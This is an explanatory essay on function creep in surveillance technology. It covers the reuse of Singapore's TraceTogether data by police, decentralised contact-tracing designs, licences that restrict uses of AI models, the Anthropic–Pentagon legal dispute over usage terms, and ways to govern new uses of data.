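Singapore's government promised to use its TraceTogether system only for contact tracing, although an existing law allowed another use. The system, launched in March 2020, used a phone app or a small token to record which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. According to Vulcan Post (2021), the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised in June 2020 to use the data "purely for contact tracing. Period." The scheme's privacy statement made the same commitment, according to Reuters' *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021).

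On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code empowered the police to obtain any data, including TraceTogether's. Balakrishnan said he had not been aware of this. The opposition politician Gerald Giam told parliament, in a speech he published as *TraceTogether and police investigations* (2021), that he had thought Tan's answer less likely because of the government's earlier assurances.

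Four days after Tan's reply, the government acknowledged its "error in not stating" that the Code applied to TraceTogether. It did so in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement from the ministry for digital development (MDDI), which also promised a law. Parliament passed the law on 2 February under an urgent procedure.

The new rules, set out in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), allowed police to use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killing, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. These limits overrode any other law. An official who misused the data could receive a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Agencies also had to delete the personal data as soon as practicable after the pandemic, though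 researchers could use anonymised records.

The law narrowed the police's existing powers, since the Code let them request the data in other investigations too. But it confirmed a use that Balakrishnan had publicly ruled out. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. The murder took place before Balakrishnan made his promise. The government closed TraceTogether in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

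The damage to public trust is hard to measure. More than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a token by February 2021, but this doesn't show that they trusted it, because the government had announced that people would need one to enter many public places. The case shows that a promise from the person in charge is a weak limit if nobody checks which laws override it. An engineer on the project could have asked a government lawyer about such laws before the launch.

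A clear law can also fail if the data remain accessible. German law forbade police to use the records of Luca, a private app people used to check in to restaurants and events. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. At their request, the local health office obtained other guests' details by having the system treat the matter as an infection case. The data were encrypted, but the health office and the restaurant could unlock them together, and both cooperated. Police contacted 21 people as possible witnesses, and prosecutors later apologised.

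### Decentralised contact tracing

Other contact-tracing apps left the authorities with almost nothing to reuse. In April 2020, a group of mainly European researchers published a decentralised design called DP-3T, and Apple and Google soon built a similar system into their phones. It works as follows:

1. Each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to generate codes that change every few minutes.
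2. The phone broadcasts these codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the phone's recent daily keys to a public server.
4. Every other phone regularly downloads these keys, recalculates the codes and checks whether it has stored any of them.
5. If it finds enough matches, it warns its owner.

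Suppose 100 people test positive and each has been near ten others. In a centralised system, officials may end up with the names of the 100 patients and their 1,000 contacts, and the times when they met. In the decentralised system, the server holds at most 14 daily keys for each patient, or 1,400 random numbers. A detective who obtained all of them would learn nothing about who had met whom. He might in principle compare the codes on two suspects' phones, but he would have to seize both, and the phones delete old codes after about two weeks.

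If a government abandons a decentralised contact-tracing app, it can collect more data from then on, but it can't recover a list of past meetings that never existed. A law against police access doesn't give the same protection, because if parliament repeals it, detectives can search the records that officials already hold.

This protection left health authorities with less information. They could not phone people the app had warned, check that they stayed at home, offer them help, or see that several patients had been to the same party. It was also harder to find out how many of the people warned were infected. Singapore's government rejected the Apple and Google design because of this loss of information. MDDI credits TraceTogether and the country's other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. That figure covers all the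 tools together and doesn't show how a decentralised app would have performed.

Decentralised apps could still be useful. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which had about 16.5 million regular users, sent 1.7 million warnings in roughly its first three months. They calculated by one method that it had prevented about 284,000 infections, and by another that it had prevented about 594,000. Nobody can say how many more infections a centralised app would have prevented with the same users, or how many people would have refused to install it.

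The design also gave Apple and Google power over elected governments. Britain's first app was centralised, but in tests it detected only 4 per cent of nearby iPhones, compared with 75 per cent of Android phones, because Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth in the background. The government dropped it in June 2020. France asked Apple to relax the restriction for its own centralised app, and Apple refused. The two companies in effect decided what health ministries could know, which protected privacy but gave voters no say in the decision.

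### Limits built into other systems

Designers can't always avoid collecting sensitive data. Paul's city can't pay a refund without knowing who was on the late bus, but it needs that information only briefly. Automatic deletion would give his database much of the protection of a decentralised app, since a detective who arrives in June couldn't search January's journeys. The city could turn off the deletion, but someone would have to give the order, and the city would then have to wait for new records to accumulate.

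The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed building purpose limitation into the software of systems that must keep their data. A police program that predicts crime, for example, would pause when a search might not fit the program's purpose and wait for a person to approve the search. Kornweitz objects that a pause can hurt people, such as someone who can't receive official documents until the system processes their data. He also doubts that designers can control how people use a system.

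His first objection is a reason to design the pause carefully, for instance by letting a routine application go through while a person reviews an unusual search. The second is a good reason not to rely on software alone, but it applies much less to deletion and decentralisation, which work by leaving less data to use.

Ines has fewer technical options. She could add a check that makes her program reject footage from street cameras, but anyone with the code could delete the check. She could instead keep the code on her own server and have rescue teams send her their footage. She would then know who was using the program and could refuse a police force that wanted to monitor a protest. But hikers often get lost where there is no phone signal, and a rescue team that can't upload its footage can't use her program.

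### Licences that forbid certain uses

If Ines releases her code, she can still attach conditions to it. Copyright lets her decide who may copy her program, and a licence is her permission to copy it. A use-restricting licence gives that permission only to people who avoid certain uses, such as tracking a person without consent. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission, and Ines can sue them. In a 2008 case about model railway software, an American appeals court confirmed that a programmer who makes software freely available can enforce licence conditions through copyright law.

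Developers have released several large AI models under licences that restrict their use. BigScience, an international group of researchers, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under terms that forbid a list of harmful uses and require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the restrictions too. Without the second requirement, one person could accept the terms and then give the model to everyone else with no restrictions.

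The restrictions have to be specific. The programmer Douglas Crockford once released software on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil", which is too vague for a judge to apply. Specific terms can also have drawbacks. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that discriminate between fields of use. Many projects will therefore refuse to include Ines's code if she forbids surveillance, and some of those projects may supply rescue services.

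A licence also works only against people who fear a lawsuit. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back. Within days, it announced an exception allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

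Like export controls, licences restrict products more easily than ideas. Copyright covers Ines's code, but a competent programmer could read her paper and write a new version. Her licence would probably deter a company that sells cameras to European cities, since its lawyers check the terms of the software it uses, but it would not deter a secret police force. Adding the terms takes her an hour, so even this partial protection may be worth having if it doesn't keep the code from rescue teams.

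### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier has more control if customers need its continuing cooperation. Anthropic had such a relationship with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

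In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful but still dangerous.

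The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts on security grounds. He used two laws to do so, and Anthropic challenged the use of one in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

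The Department mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaves during a war. He also said that Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the Department could call in real time to ask for an exception, which commanders in combat might be unable to do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

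Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. It also produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Department's requests to Claude and could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. Its restrictions were purely contractual. This lack of access weakens the claim that Anthropic could sabotage an operation, but it also means that the company could not check whether the Department was keeping to the terms.

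On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

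On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The central legal question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that it does not, and read "manipulate" in the law as simply operating or controlling something skilfully. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in court.

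Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and subversion, and said it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling remained in effect because it concerned a different law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would.

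The two sides disagree about who should set the limits on a powerful technology. The Department answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's executives are unelected. But companies ordinarily decide what to sell and on what terms, and Anthropic believed the law had not kept up with what its product could do. Someone can accept the Department's view of who should decide and still think the designation went too far, or think Anthropic's terms were wise and still doubt that a supplier should set them.

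The case is mixed evidence on whether contracts can limit how a technology is used. The restrictions lasted as long as the customer accepted them, and Anthropic kept its promise not to agree to the two uses. But it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have done more to determine whose model the Department used than what the Department did with it.

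The size of the penalty also affects how much blame other builders deserve. A small company that drops its restrictions to avoid losing most of its customers has a better excuse than Paul, who could have added automatic deletion without risking anything.

### New uses that do good

Strict limits would also prevent valuable uses. If police could identify a murderer from TraceTogether data, many people would think it wrong not to use it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the medical system that rated Black patients as too healthy. They analysed the system in a way its makers had not planned, including by race, which the system did not use. Kornweitz regards their study as a beneficial form of function creep. A rule that confined health data to the treatment of each patient would have prevented the discovery.

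The course page *function creep* proposes a way to keep such uses without accepting all others. Anyone who wants to add a function that transforms a system should announce it, assess its risks as thoroughly as those of the original system, have an independent body evaluate it if possible, and let the public debate it. Koops thinks contestable changes deserve such debate. Small improvements could go ahead as usual.

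Judging each new use separately can be better than banning them all. Suppose people propose ten new uses for a database, of which seven would each do 10 units of good and three would each do 20 units of harm. Forbidding all ten yields 0, and allowing all ten yields 70 − 60 = 10. A council that judges each use correctly four times out of five would on average allow 5.6 good uses and 0.6 harmful ones, which yields 56 − 12 = 44, less the time and money spent on debate. Leaving the debates aside, a complete ban would be better only if each harmful use did more than about 93 units of harm.

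But the result depends on the council's judgement. If the council did no better than tossing a coin, it would achieve 35 − 30 = 5, which is worse than allowing everything. A council could also be consistently biased, for example by approving uses that help most voters and harm a minority. Britain's Parliament voted in public for each expansion of its DNA database, and Black men bore much of the burden. An open vote therefore isn't enough unless the people affected by the new use can make their case and someone independent has examined that use.

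It is also hard to decide which changes need a debate. If the transport office is allowed to classify its own requests, it will call the search for fare-dodgers routine. A rule with clear triggers would be more reliable. The city could require a public decision whenever a new organisation gets access to the records, whenever the records could be used to penalise someone, or whenever an official wants to join them to another database. The last trigger would also have applied to some of the changes that turned American border systems into tools for immigration enforcement inside the country.

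Singapore's experience offers some support for making decisions openly, even late. The debate began only because a politician asked the right question, and parliament passed the law in a hurry. Yet the police ended up with much less access than before. If the debate had taken place before the launch, people would have known the rules when they decided whether to install the app.

In urgent cases, a judge could approve a single use without changing the system's general purpose. Police who need bus records to find a kidnapped child can't wait for a council meeting. But each approval should be included in a public count, so that the council notices if exceptions become routine.

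### What evidence would settle the question

The contact-tracing systems of 2020 are the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. Within a few months, dozens of countries built systems for the same purpose, some centralised and some not, and some with a law against other uses. Researchers could ask each government how often police requested and obtained the data, and check the answers against court records. Suppose they studied 20 centralised and 20 decentralised systems, and found that police had used data from six of the centralised ones and none of the others. If the design made no difference, the chance that all six would be centralised is only about 1 per cent.

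The comparison would still not be entirely fair, because governments that worry about privacy may both choose decentralised apps and restrain their police. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar laws and police powers. They would also have to check whether the protection made the apps less effective, by comparing how quickly infected people's contacts stayed at home under each design.

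Evidence about contracts is harder to get because users who break the terms have a reason to hide it. Investigators could study licences by searching commercial products for restricted code and asking companies that decided against using such code whether the terms were the reason. An inspector with security clearance could check compliance with a military contract by examining records of how the customer used the model. If inspectors regularly found violations, there would be little reason to rely on a contract without inspection.

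The results would help us decide what to expect of builders. If deletion and decentralised designs usually keep a technology to its original purpose, while promises and licences usually fail to, Paul would be much more to blame for keeping ten years of journey data than Ines would be for forgetting to attach a licence. If laws work nearly as well as designs, Paul could reasonably keep more data for useful research, provided the city had passed such a law before he collected it.
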